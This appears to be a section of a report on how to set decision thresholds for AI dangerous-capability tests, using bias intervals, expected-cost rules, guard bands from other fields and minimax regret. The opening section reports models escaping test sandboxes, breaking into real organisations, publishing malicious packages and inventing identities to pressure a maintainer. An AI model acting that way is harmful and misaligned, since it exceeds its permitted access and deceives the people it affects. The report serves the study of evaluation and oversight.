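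### When models under test reached real systems

In 2026 several hacking tests produced the opposite kind of evidence, because the models attacked real targets, which none of the evaluators had intended. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were instructed to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional network and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

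In two of the incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target and broke into a real company instead, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. A grader that checked only for the hidden text would have missed these break-ins. In the other incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour, and the model used stolen login details to get further into a security company.

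Real defences can be weaker than those in a test. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

Other defences held during a hacking test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that models took against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it judged that some attempts came close to succeeding.

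These incidents show that models could break into some real organisations without a human directing each step. They don't give a success rate, because most runs gave the model no reason to attack anything outside the test. The models also targeted whatever they happened to find. One scanned about 9,000 targets before it got into one, whereas the insider needs to get through one particular network.

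### Why the two errors don't simply cancel

The available measurements of how much tests overstate and understate ability use different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other. METR's maintainers found a gap of 24 percentage points in accepted code, while AISI found a gain of 12 hours in the length of hacking tasks.

The two errors can also overlap. According to METR's report on the maintainers' reviews, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), better elicitation could probably remove many of the faults behind that gap. An evaluator who subtracted 24 points because the test was too tidy, then made a separate allowance for weak elicitation, could count the same fault twice.

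Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether more realistic studies, such as Active Site's trial, overstate or understate AI's real effects in biology. Such a trial measures the model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it. Many participants may be slow to learn, which would make the trial understate what a practised user could do. But the trial also spared participants steps that an attacker would face, which could make it overstate the real effect. Righetti still takes the result as a sign that the risk from the models of the time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

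### Building a bias interval

One way to avoid double counting is to imagine a full-effort score. This is the score the model would get on the same test if evaluators elicited it as well as its real users would. The bias then splits into two parts:

bias = overstatement − understatement

overstatement = full-effort score − real-world ability

understatement = full-effort score − actual score

Combining the two parts cancels out the full-effort score and leaves the bias, which is defined as the score minus real-world ability. METR's 24 points do not measure the overstatement in this sense, because better elicitation could have changed both the automatic grades and the maintainers' verdicts.

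Evaluators who can't measure either part exactly may still be able to give each a range. The ends of the bias interval are then:

lowest bias = smallest overstatement − largest understatement

highest bias = largest overstatement − smallest understatement

The interval in the running example could have arisen as follows. Experts reviewed the work of last year's models, elicited at full effort, and found that the test overstated those models' ability by 12 points. This year's model may handle messy work better, possibly well enough to close the gap, so the overstatement is between 0 and 12 points. The evaluators also know that on similar tests each doubling of the token cap has added up to 2 points. They think an attacker could use up to 64 times as many tokens as they did, which is six doublings, so the understatement could be as large as 12 points. If more tokens no longer raise the model's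 score, the understatement is 0.

| | Overstatement | Understatement | Bias | Real-world ability if the score is 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bias | 0 | 12 | −12 | 57 |
| Highest bias | 12 | 0 | +12 | 33 |

The true interval may be narrower, because this method assumes that the smallest value of one error can occur together with the largest value of the other. Long tasks tend to be messy and use many tokens, so a test that leaves them out or cuts them short could have large errors in both directions. If the evaluators knew that the two errors never differed by more than 4 points, the bias would lie between −4 and +4. A model with a score of 45 would then have a real-world ability of at most 49, which is below the danger line. But to establish that 4-point limit, they would have to measure both errors on the same tasks.

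A test can also overstate what users could get from a model. Evaluators may be better than novices at getting answers out of it, as the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest. An evaluator worried about novices should then allow for a full-effort score below the measured one. The range would be different for expert attackers, even with the same model and test.

### Why the interval depends on the field and the model

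AISI finds that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. Tests are therefore more likely to greatly understate ability in hacking than in fields where feedback is slow or absent. For novices in a laboratory, the overstatement may matter more, because extra computing does not improve their manual skills.

Even within one field, bigger budgets can help on some tests and not others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that they raised scores on offensive hacking challenges but brought no meaningful improvement on defensive security work. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI research tasks where agents had to improve other models. Extra tokens helped on easier tasks, although most of the benefit came early. On harder tasks, the agents spent the extra tokens refining their initial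 strategy when they needed a different one.

Newer models generally gain more from a larger token cap. On AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours with a larger cap, while older models gained less. Yet McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to gain less from several fresh attempts, perhaps because they make better use of one long attempt. This finding is tentative because it rests on only six models. If it holds, allowing only one attempt understates older models' ability more, the opposite of the effect of a small token cap.

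Evaluators can't assume that a model has hidden ability just because it ran out of tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports an international exercise in which one model hit its cap of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but doubling the cap barely helped. Suppose the model in the running example were like this, raising the cap further had no effect, and evaluators could rule out the other causes of understatement. Its bias interval would then run from 0 to +12, and a score of 45 would put its real-world ability between 33 and 45, below the line. Another model with the same score could be above the line if its results were still improving when the test stopped.

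## Choosing the cutoff by expected cost

In the running example, the model that scored 45 could be on either side of the danger line at 50. One response was to leave the cutoff score at 50 too, on the grounds that the possible errors offset each other. A decision-maker can check this reasoning by calculating the average cost of each choice, then pick the one with the lower cost.

### When it is worth acting

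Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the danger line, *M* the cost of a missed danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as safe is a mistake only if it is above the line, and treating it as dangerous is a mistake only if it is below:

expected cost of treating it as safe = *p* × *M*

expected cost of treating it as dangerous = (1 − *p*) × *F*

Acting is the better choice once *p* × *M* is at least (1 − *p*) × *F*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*F* + *M*) ≥ *F*, so the rule is:

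act when *p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

In the example, *F* is 1 and *M* is 9, so the decision-maker should treat the model as dangerous when the probability of danger reaches 10%. At a probability of 20%, treating the model as safe has an expected cost of 1.8 units, and treating it as dangerous has an expected cost of 0.8. At 5%, the figures are 0.45 and 0.95, so it is better to treat the model as safe. The decision-maker will therefore often treat models as dangerous when they are probably safe.

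This rule is standard in statistics. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses it to decide whether a manufacturing process is precise enough to approve. Approving a bad process can lead to product failures and recalls, while rejecting a good one can delay a launch. The paper converts the ratio of these costs into a tolerable probability of failure, and then converts that probability into a margin on the measured score. The same two steps work for a dangerous-capability test, except that a high score indicates danger.

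### From a probability to a cutoff score

To get a probability from a score, the decision-maker needs a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each level of ability was before the test. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every level as equally plausible. Suppose also that the evaluators run the test once and that the noise follows a normal distribution with the usual standard deviation of 5 points. If they knew the bias, the probability of danger would be:

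*p* = Φ((score − bias − 50) / 5)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. It equals 10% when *z* is −1.28, so the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations, or 6.4 points, below where it would be without noise:

cutoff score = 50 + bias − 6.4

A known bias is easy to handle because it moves the cutoff by the same number of points. With no bias, the cutoff is 43.6. It rises to 55.6 if the test overstates ability by 12 points and falls to 31.6 if the test understates ability by 12 points.

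Now suppose that every bias from −12 to +12 is equally likely, so the decision-maker has to average *p* over all of them. At a score of 43.6, the cutoff with no bias, the average is about 25%, far above the 10% that justifies acting. The average falls to 10% only at a score of about 38.8, which becomes the new cutoff. Not knowing the direction of the bias has lowered the cutoff by almost another 5 points, even though the cutoffs for the two extreme biases, 55.6 and 31.6, average 43.6.

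The errors don't cancel, even when the two extreme biases are the same size. With no bias, a score of 43.6 means a 10% probability of danger. If the test overstates ability by 12 points, the probability drops almost to zero, but this is a fall of only about 10 percentage points because the probability was already low. If the test understates ability by 12 points, the model's ability is probably around 55.6, and the probability of danger rises by 77 percentage points to 87%.

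The direction of the shift depends on which error costs more:

| Cost of a missed danger : cost of a false alarm | Cutoff with no bias | Cutoff with any bias from −12 to +12 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 43.6 | 38.8 |
| 1 : 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 : 9 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

When the costs are equal, the errors offset each other, and the cutoff belongs at the danger line. If a false alarm were nine times as costly as a missed danger, the cutoff should be 61.2. In general, when the direction of the bias is unknown, the cutoff should move further from the danger line, toward the side that protects against the costlier error.

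### What more test runs can and can't do

Part of the margin covers noise, and that part shrinks with more runs. Jiang and Yang make their margin a multiple of the standard error, which falls with the square root of the sample size. The multiple for a cost ratio of 9 to 1 is 1.28, as above. For the average of several runs, the cutoffs in the example are:

| Number of runs | Cutoff with no bias | Cutoff with any bias from −12 to +12 |
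|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6 | 38.8 |
| 25 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| 100 | 49.4 | 40.4 |

With no bias, 100 runs almost eliminate the margin, but with an unknown bias they only reduce it from 11.2 points to 9.6, and further runs make no difference. An evaluator who based the margin only on the standard error would set the cutoff very close to 50 after 100 runs, even though the possible bias had not shrunk.

The remaining 9.6 points are easy to derive. Once the noise is gone, a model's ability is equally likely to be anywhere within 12 points of its average score. For scores between 38 and 62, the share of that range above the danger line is:

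*p* = (score − 38) / 24

Setting *p* to 10% gives a cutoff of 40.4. More generally, if the bias interval is centred on zero and every value in it is equally likely:

safety margin = half the width of the interval × (*M* − *F*) / (*M* + *F*)

In the example, this is 12 × 8/10, or 9.6 points.

The score of 45 was a settled average, so *p* is 7/24, or about 29%. The expected cost is 2.6 units if the model is treated as safe and 0.7 if it is treated as dangerous. The decision-maker should therefore treat it as dangerous, even though it is probably below the line and a cutoff of 50 would have classified it as safe.

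Better evidence about the bias can reverse this. If evaluators could show that the bias lay between −4 and +4, the margin would be 3.2 points and the cutoff 46.8, so a model scoring 45 could go ahead. If the interval isn't centred on zero, the cutoff also moves by its midpoint. For instance, if evaluators have ruled out understatement and the bias lies between 0 and +12, the cutoff is 50 + 6 − 4.8 = 51.2. This is slightly above the danger line, even though a missed danger still costs nine times as much.

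### How the assumptions affect the cutoff

These cutoffs depend on the flat prior, which is hard to defend as a description of anyone's beliefs. Evaluators usually know how the developer's last model did and roughly how fast models improve. Suppose they expected an ability of about 30, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A settled score of 45 would then mean a 5% probability of danger, and the cutoff would be 49.7. If they had expected about 60 with the same uncertainty, the probability would be 59% and the cutoff 38.7. The choice of prior can matter as much as the whole safety margin.

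A prior based on previous models also includes the test's bias if evaluators used the same test to estimate those models' abilities. A test that has understated the abilities of several models in a row will make the next one look unlikely to be dangerous. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose a reassuring prior, and an outsider may find it hard to prove the choice wrong.

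The assumption that every bias is equally likely matters less in this case. If the bias could only be −12 or +12 points, with equal probability, the cutoff for a settled average would be 38. If the probability were highest at zero bias and fell in a straight line to zero at 12 points either way, the cutoff would be 43.4. A model that scored 45 would be above both cutoffs.

The cost ratio is harder to settle, because people disagree about how bad the two errors are. But the margin grows more slowly as the ratio rises. The cutoff for a settled average is 44 at a ratio of 3 to 1, 40.4 at 9 to 1, and 38.2 at 99 to 1. The margin can't exceed 12 points, so people who disagree about whether a missed danger is 9 times or 99 times as bad as a false alarm should choose nearly the same cutoff. For the model that scored 45, acting is better if a missed danger is at least 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

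The disagreement matters more when the decision-maker doesn't bear all the costs. If a developer bears the full cost of a false alarm but only a ninth of the cost of a missed danger, the two errors cost it the same amount. Its own expected cost is then lowest at a cutoff of 50, while society's is lowest at 40.4. A developer that correctly applied the expected-cost rule to its own costs would therefore set the cutoff almost 10 points too high for society.

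So far, every missed danger has counted as 9 units of harm, however far the model was over the line. Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the distance above the line, and that a model with an ability of 56 would cause 9 units. A model with an ability of 62 is twice as far over the line and would cause 36. A model equally likely to have an ability of 50 or 62 has an average ability of 56, but the uncertainty doubles its expected harm to 18.

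This doesn't always lower the cutoff. Under the same assumption, models just over the line do little harm, so the cutoff for a settled average rises from 40.4 to 44. But uncertainty about the bias matters more. If the interval doubled in width, to −24 to +24, the margin would double from 9.6 points to 19.2 under the original fixed cost. With harm that grows with the square of the distance, it would more than double, from 6 points to about 16. A fixed cost may therefore be a tolerable simplification when the bias interval is narrow, but it can mislead when the interval is wide.

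Models of the same family probably share much of their bias, because they have similar training and take the same tests. If ten models all score 45, on average 2.9 of them are above the danger line. If their biases are independent, there is a 3% chance that none is above the line and almost no chance that all ten are. If they share one bias and have the same ability, those chances rise to 71% and 29%.

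The expected number of missed dangers is the same in both cases, so the rule gives the same cutoff, provided that ten dangerous models do ten times the harm of one. They could do more than that by overwhelming defenders who would have coped with one. They could also do less, since an attacker who already has access to one dangerous model may gain little from another nine.

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser are very sceptical of the argument, made by some, that the loss from an accident grows with the square of the number of deaths. This would imply that society should do no more to prevent a million separate deaths than to prevent one accident that kills 1,000 people. They add that even if a large accident is worse than many small ones, that is a reason to count its cost as higher, not to exaggerate its probability.

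### Margins in measurement, toxicology and medicine

Other fields have long set limits for tests that can be wrong. In measurement, a guard band is the gap between a legal or technical limit and the value at which an inspector acts. It corresponds to the safety margin here. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written to help laboratories judge whether an item meets a specification, describes the guard band as a safety factor built into the decision. Without one, an item that measures exactly at the limit may have up to a 50% chance of being over it.

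*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the international organisation for measurement in law and trade, describes guard bands, which are margins on either side of a limit. To avoid accepting bad items, an inspector can set the cutoff inside the limit by two standard deviations of the measurement error. If the uncertainty about an item's true value is normally distributed, the chance of wrongly accepting it is then at most 2.3%. For a single run of the test in the example, this would mean a cutoff of 40 before any allowance for bias. Under the expected-cost rule, a 2.3% tolerance makes sense if wrongly accepting an item is about 43 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

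For speeding fines, the guard band goes the other way. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar's standard error is 2% of the speed. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. Anyone who requires that much certainty is acting as though a wrongful ticket were roughly 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go, because that is the ratio at which this cutoff minimises expected cost.

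The guide also shows how using a guard band leads to good items being rejected. A factory makes resistors, and about 10 in every 100 fall outside the specification. With a narrow guard band, the inspection lets through only one of the 10 bad resistors, but it also rejects 7 of the 90 good ones. These numbers depend on the factory as well as the measuring instrument. If the factory rarely made resistors close to the limit, the inspection would make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The prior is the distribution of resistances the factory usually produces, which it can measure with a more accurate instrument.

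Measurement specialists differ most from AI evaluators in how they deal with bias. OIML assumes that they have already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of, so its guard bands cover the error that remains. In another of its examples, a laboratory tests farm animals for the steroid nandrolone, which has a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory adds a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples, measures them, and finds no significant systematic error. It then sets its own cutoff at 2.37 to allow for random error. AI evaluators can't check a capability test this way because they have no model whose real-world ability they know in advance.

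ILAC's alternative to a simple pass or fail would be easier to borrow. A laboratory can report a "conditional pass" for a result inside the guard band and a "conditional fail" for a result just over the limit. With a limit of 50 and a margin of 9.6 points, a settled score below 40.4 would be a pass, and one between 40.4 and 50 would be a conditional pass. A developer could respond to a conditional pass with lighter safeguards than it would use for a clear fail, if such safeguards exist and work. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurements are made, because a result can pass under one guard band and fail under another.

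Toxicologists use much larger margins, because they often have to estimate a safe dose for people from experiments on animals. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered in chemical risk assessment* (2023) traces the usual method to Lehman and Fitzhugh, who in 1954 proposed taking the highest dose that had no effect on animals and dividing it by 100. Toxicologists later explained the 100 as two factors of ten. One allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than average:

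safe dose for people = highest dose with no effect in animals / (10 × 10)

If rats show no effect at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5. Toxicologists may add further factors when the data are poor, for example when the animal study was short.

This method needs no new evidence about each chemical, but the true difference between rats and people varies from one chemical to another. *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* points out that a fixed factor can therefore allow for too much uncertainty or too little. A fixed safety margin for every AI test would have the same weakness, since the bias interval for a hacking test may be very different from the one for a biology test.

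Drug regulators come closest to an explicit calculation of expected cost, at least in theory. Before approving a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conventionally wants a trial that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated the error rate that would minimise the expected harm to patients from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the standard one. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the standard.

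An earlier version of the study, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), shows where the difference comes from. They used public health statistics to rate the severity of each disease from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the harmful effects of medical treatment 0.07. They also assumed that a drug entering a trial has a 50% chance of working. For pancreatic cancer, wrongly rejecting a good drug is then about ten times as bad as wrongly approving a useless one with side effects. Putting their figures into the expected-cost rule gives:

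pancreatic cancer: approve if the chance that the drug works is at least 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), or 9%

prostate cancer: approve if the chance is at least 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.05), or 58%

These percentages are probabilities that a particular drug works, given its trial results. They differ from the 2.5% standard, which is the chance that a useless drug will pass.

The same reasoning suggests that a developer should have different margins for different dangers, even when its tests are equally uncertain. A missed danger in biology may do far more harm than one in hacking. However, Montazerhodjat and Lo could base their cost estimates on national data about deaths and disability, whereas nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused with the help of AI. The 9 to 1 ratio in the running example is therefore a judgement, as any developer's ratio would be.

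Montazerhodjat and Lo also run their calculation backwards, to find the costs that would make a given threshold the best one. This works for AI cutoffs too. Suppose a decision-maker accepts a flat prior and a bias interval from −12 to +12, with every value equally likely, but leaves the cutoff at 50. That cutoff is best only if a missed danger is no worse than a false alarm. A decision-maker who wouldn't defend that view in public should choose a different cutoff.

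### When several people each add a margin

Nichols and Zeckhauser object to building caution into every step of a risk estimate. In the 1980s, analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks in steps, working out how much of a chemical escapes, how much of it people take in, and how dangerous each dose is. At each step they tended to choose an assumption that gave a high estimate. These overestimates multiply, even though each choice might seem prudent. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and analysts set each at twice its expected value, the final estimate is 32 times the expected risk.

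*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (1994) describes the general pattern. If analysts multiply several independent factors and set each at a high percentile, the result is at a still higher percentile of the total risk. Take three factors that are equally uncertain, with normally distributed logarithms. The 95th percentile of each is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle value. On the logarithmic scale, the three excesses add up to 3 × 1.645 standard deviations, while the standard deviation of the total is only √3 times that of one factor:

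(3 × 1.645) / √3 = 2.85

A value 2.85 standard deviations above the middle is at about the 99.8th percentile. Analysts who thought they were accepting a 5% chance of underestimating the risk have accepted a chance of about 0.2%.

Overestimating risks can lead to unnecessary safeguards. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that it can also make people less safe, because analysts overestimate some risks more than others. Suppose substance A is actually twice as dangerous as substance B. If analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator will then focus on B, the less dangerous substance, and if it bans B, people may use more of A.

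Something like this almost happened when the EPA decided to limit lead in petrol. Critics worried that the change would increase benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the risk from benzene by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than normal. Its estimates for lead, by contrast, covered only effects that studies had found at or near everyday levels, and its estimate of deaths from heart disease and strokes included only white men aged 40 to 59. Comparing the two figures could have blocked the limit on lead, but it didn't, partly because even the exaggerated benzene risk was small, at fewer than four cancers a year from petrol stations. Further analysis also suggested that less lead would probably mean less benzene overall.

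An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose its biology team assumes the most skilled attacker and the best possible elicitation, then adds a safety margin, while its hacking team adds only a margin. The biology results will look more alarming even if the hacking danger is greater. Nichols and Zeckhauser also expected that policymakers who knew risk estimates were inflated would start ignoring them and respond to other considerations, such as short-term political pressure.

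The objection applies when people add caution in several places without tracking the total. The expected-cost rule adds caution only once. Evaluators describe each source of error as accurately as they can, including their uncertainty about it. Someone then combines the sources into a single distribution for the bias and applies the 9 to 1 cost ratio to it. The ratio makes the decision cautious without distorting anyone's estimate of the model's ability.

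Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend much the same division of labour for chemicals. Suppose scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes 1 cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes 10 per 100,000. Nichols and Zeckhauser would use the average weighted by probability, about 2 per 100,000, and leave policymakers to decide how much it is worth spending to prevent a cancer. A cautious agency would use the higher figure instead of the average.

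Combining the sources of bias before setting a margin can change the cutoff substantially, as a variation on the running example shows. Suppose the bias has three independent sources, each normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the noise has been averaged away. If three teams each subtract enough to cover their own source with 95% confidence, each subtracts 6.6 points, and the cutoff falls from 50 to 30.3. If one person combines the sources first, the total bias has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so a single margin with 95% confidence is 11.4 points and the cutoff is 38.6. This is more than 8 points higher than the first cutoff, with the same evidence and the same confidence level.

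This calculation assumes that the sources are independent. If they always moved together, adding the three separate margins would give the right total, and treating the sources as independent would make the margin too small. Errors in AI tests may well be related, for example when a test leaves out long tasks. One person who sees all the sources can at least allow for such links, which three teams working separately can't do.

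Some members of a US National Academies committee defended cautious default assumptions, arguing that the EPA should give equal weight to whether each default is scientifically plausible and whether it tends to protect public health when the science is uncertain. But hidden safety margins can undermine a target an agency has set openly. The EPA had decided that, after the clean-up of a toxic waste site, no more than 5% to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993), the agency's own instructions for calculating exposure distorted that decision.

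Toxicologists have since developed ways to calculate the combined effect of their factors. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessment* (2018), from the European Food Safety Authority, describes one that measures how cautious the standard tenfold factors are and lets analysts replace them with figures for a particular chemical. But *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) questions how reliable such calculations are, because they need an accurate distribution for each factor and for any links between factors, and analysts generally just assume that the factors are independent. In one set of hypothetical cases, choosing a different distribution changed the conclusion. A single explicit margin for an AI test has the same weakness, because it requires a probability for every possible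 bias, and the evidence may not support those probabilities.

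## Choosing without probabilities: worst case and regret

For a settled average, the expected-cost cutoff of 40.4 depends on treating every bias from −12 to +12 as equally likely. Evaluators may have good evidence for the two ends of that interval but none for how likely each value within it is. Economists who advise on new policies often have the same problem, for instance when the only trial of a policy took place in another country. Some have developed decision rules that need only the interval.

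### What unlimited data would leave unknown

A quantity is partially identified when unlimited data of the same kind would narrow it to a range but not a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the idea with missing answers. Suppose 20% of a random sample don't answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% of those who do answer say yes. If researchers know nothing about the people who didn't answer, the share of the population that would say yes is between 48% and 68%. A sample ten times as large would have about ten times as many missing answers, so the range would still be 20 points wide.

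The model that scored 45 in the running example is in the same position. Even after unlimited test runs, its ability could be anywhere from 33 to 57, so we still wouldn't know the right action.

Combining data from different sources can narrow the range. In another of Manski's examples, three clinicians' records give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for a patient's chance of survival. If the three groups of patients have the same chance of survival, it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 50% and 60%. Two capability tests with different faults could narrow the range for a model's ability in the same way, if both bias intervals are right.

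Stronger assumptions also narrow the range, but Manski warns that they make the conclusion less credible. One such assumption is that every bias is equally likely. The alternative is to keep the whole range and look for a reasonable way to act on it.

### A standard that no rule fails

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) examines three standards for judging the decision rules of a policy-maker who can introduce a new policy or keep the status quo. In this report, the new policy is releasing a model (treating it as safe), and the status quo is withholding it.

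Their results assume that the stakes grow in proportion to the distance from the point of indifference, whereas the costs used so far were fixed. Suppose releasing a model costs society 1 unit for every point of ability above 50, and withholding it costs 1 unit for every point below 50.

Admissibility is the weakest of the three standards. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well whatever the truth is, and does better in at least one case. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when a problem is partially identified and the noise is normally distributed, every rule is admissible. Even a rule that releases only the models most likely to be dangerous, those scoring above 62, is therefore admissible.

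To see why, suppose a new rule is proposed as an improvement on an existing one. Take models with an average score of 45, whose ability could be 33 or 57. If the new rule releases them more often than the old one, it does worse when their ability is 57. If it releases them less often, it does worse when their ability is 33. To be an improvement, the new rule must therefore release them exactly as often as the old one, and the same is true for every average score between 38 and 62. When the noise is normally distributed, two rules that match over a whole range of average scores are effectively the same rule, so the new rule can't be an improvement.

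If the bias were known, any rule other than a single cutoff would be inadmissible, so admissibility would be more useful. The result also assumes normally distributed noise, which is occasionally so large that even a model near the danger line could get any score. If noise never exceeded a few points, only clearly dangerous models could score 90, and a rule that released them would be inadmissible. Because the theorem depends on these assumptions, it doesn't make strange rules sensible, but it does mean that nobody can use admissibility to choose between cutoffs of 40 and 50.

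### Why the worst-case rule ignores the test

Under the worst-case criterion, or maximin, a decision-maker chooses the rule whose lowest expected payoff is highest. If withholding a model has a payoff of zero, a rule that always withholds has a lowest expected payoff of zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that no rule has a higher one, so a decision-maker using maximin keeps the status quo and withholds the model regardless of the data.

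Even a very strict cutoff fails this standard. Suppose a decision-maker releases only models that score below 20 on a single run. A model with an ability of 57 and an average score of 45 would pass only if noise lowered its score by more than 25 points, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. The expected loss is tiny, but not zero. The statistician Leonard Savage called the worst-case rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951, as Manski recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019).

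The worst-case rule is less extreme if the decision-maker applies it after enough runs to remove the noise. A model with a settled score below 38 must have an ability below 50, so releasing it can do no harm. But the rule would still withhold a model with a settled score of 39, whose ability could be anywhere from 27 to 51. Releasing this model could do at most 1 unit of harm, while withholding it could forgo 23 units of benefit. The forgone benefit doesn't count because the rule compares choices only by their worst outcomes, not by how much better another choice would have been.

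### Minimax regret

Regret is how much worse a decision is than the one that would have been best had the truth been known. For a rule based on a noisy score, expected regret is the chance of making the wrong decision multiplied by the loss from that mistake. The minimax-regret rule is the one whose largest expected regret is smallest. *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004) applied this standard to choosing treatments from trial data, and much of the later work builds on it.

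Unlike the worst-case rule, minimax regret uses the test score. Always withholding would have a regret of 50 units if the model had no ability, as would always releasing if the model were at the top of the scale. Using the score avoids most of this regret.

In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) describes the largest regret as the most a policy-maker might have to pay if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision. Opocher also stresses that this guarantee applies to the procedure, averaged over the samples it might produce, and not to the outcome of any particular decision.

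### When a single cutoff is enough

Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, studied trials that may mislead even when they are large. Let *k* be the largest possible bias in either direction and *s* the standard deviation of the noise. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, summarise the solution for this case. A single cutoff at the danger line minimises the largest regret if:

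*k* ≤ √(π/2) × *s*, or about 1.25 × *s*

Below this limit, the best rule ignores the possible bias completely. Above it, no single cutoff is best.

The limit comes from working out which model causes the most regret. Take a safe model that is *d* points below the danger line, and suppose the test overstates its ability by the full *k* points. With a cutoff of 50, its expected regret is:

*d* × Φ((*k* − *d*) / *s*)

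If *k* is small compared with the noise, the largest regret comes from a model with *d* greater than *k*. Its average score is below 50, so only noise can cause a mistake. Once *k* exceeds 1.25 × *s*, the largest regret comes from a model with *d* smaller than *k*. Its average score is above 50, and the decision-maker will be wrong more often than right.

In the running example, *k* is 12 and *s* is 5 for a single run, so *k* is well above the limit of 6.3. The largest regret comes from a model with an ability of 40.4 and an average score of 52.4. It scores above 50 on 68% of runs, and its expected regret is about 6.6 units. A dangerous model with an ability of 59.6 and an average score of 47.6 has the same expected regret. Moving the cutoff would reduce one of these regrets but increase the other.

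The decision-maker can do better with partial approval in a middle band of scores:

share released = (50 + *r* − score) / (2*r*), for scores within *r* points of 50

The half-width of the band, *r*, is the positive solution of:

*r* = *k* × (2Φ(*r*/*s*) − 1)

One statement of this equation in the paper by Montiel Olea and colleagues has the sign reversed, which would leave zero as the only solution. Qiu and Stoye give it correctly. With *k* at 12 and *s* at 5, *r* is about 11.8, so the rule is:

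| Score on a single run | Share released |
|---|---|
| 38.2 or less | 100% |
| 45 | 71% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 58 | 16% |
| 61.8 or more | 0% |

The largest expected regret falls to 6 units, for a model with an average score of 50 whose ability could be 38 or 62. The rule releases half of such models on average, so the expected regret is half of 12 in both cases.

More test runs make the advantage of partial approval larger:

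| Number of runs | Largest regret with a single cutoff at 50 | Largest regret with partial approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 25 | 9.8 | 6 |
| Unlimited | 12 | 6 |

More data can make a cutoff perform worse because it removes noise, which acts as a kind of hedge. With a noisy score, a misleading test sometimes leads to the right decision by luck. Once the noise is gone, a model with an ability of 62 and an average score just under 50 gets through every time. The same effect appears if the evaluators narrow the bias interval to −4 to +4. With one or two runs, minimax regret supports a single cutoff at 50, but with three or more it calls for a middle band.

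Partial approval can take other forms. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that infinitely many rules achieve the same minimum value of the largest regret. In this example, one of them releases a share of Φ((50 − score)/8.2). At a score of 38 it would release 93% rather than 100%, and it never reaches full release or full refusal. Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the straight-line rule above because it has the narrowest middle band of any rule in a broad class.

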